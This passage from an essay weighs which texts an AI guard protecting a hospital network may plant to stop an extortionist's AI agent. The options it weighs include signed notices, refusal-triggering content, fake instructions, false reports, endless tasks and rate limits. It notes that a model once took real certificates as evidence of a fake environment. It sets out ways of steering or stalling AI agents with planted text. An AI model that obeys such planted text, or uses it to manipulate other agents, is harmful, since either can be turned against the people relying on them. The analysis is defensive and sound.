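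A signature proves only who wrote a notice, so the hospital would still have to keep the notice accurate. The agent also has to trust the system behind the signature. Claude Mythos 5 examined the certificates that secured its connections and didn't recognise the organisations that had issued them. The certificates were genuine, but it took them as evidence that the internet it had reached was fake. Developers would therefore need to give agents a reliable way to check signatures, one that an operator couldn't easily switch off. An extortionist running an open model on his own computer could still remove the check.

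### What the guard may plant

| Planted text | What it most resembles | May the guard use it? | Honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True notice | Persuasion, or a sign that a tool can read | Yes | None needed |
| Forbidden content | Blocking, or manipulation if the model responds to reasons | Not in a fake password | Block the intruder directly |
| Fake instructions | Deception by impersonation | No | A notice signed by the hospital |
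| False report | Deception | No | A true report of repaired flaws |
| Endless task | Deception that wastes resources | No | Real limits on how fast strangers can make requests |
| Opening the owner's machine | Deception followed by something close to force | No | Save the evidence and call the police |

The second verdict is the least certain. The guard could put forbidden content in a file and label it openly: "This file contains no passwords. It contains text that makes some AI models stop." This would deceive nobody, and if the model is only a tool, the text would be an unusual kind of lock. If the model responds to reasons, using the text would still be manipulation, because the content has no bearing on whether the attack is wrong. A guard with a strict rule against manipulation should therefore leave the text out unless it knows that the text only triggers a provider's filter.

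Real limits on requests can achieve part of what the endless task does. If every unknown visitor must wait ten seconds between requests, an agent that needs 300 requests will take at least 50 minutes, unless it can use several accounts at once. The guard can announce the limit, because it works even on an intruder who knows about it.

The hospital's engineers aren't bound by the guard's rule. They may decide that an ordinary decoy, or even a false report, is justified against someone who is endangering patients. The guard shouldn't get around its own rule by suggesting the lie to them. If the extortionist asks whether a particular database is a decoy, the guard can decline to answer, as it does with every other question about the network.
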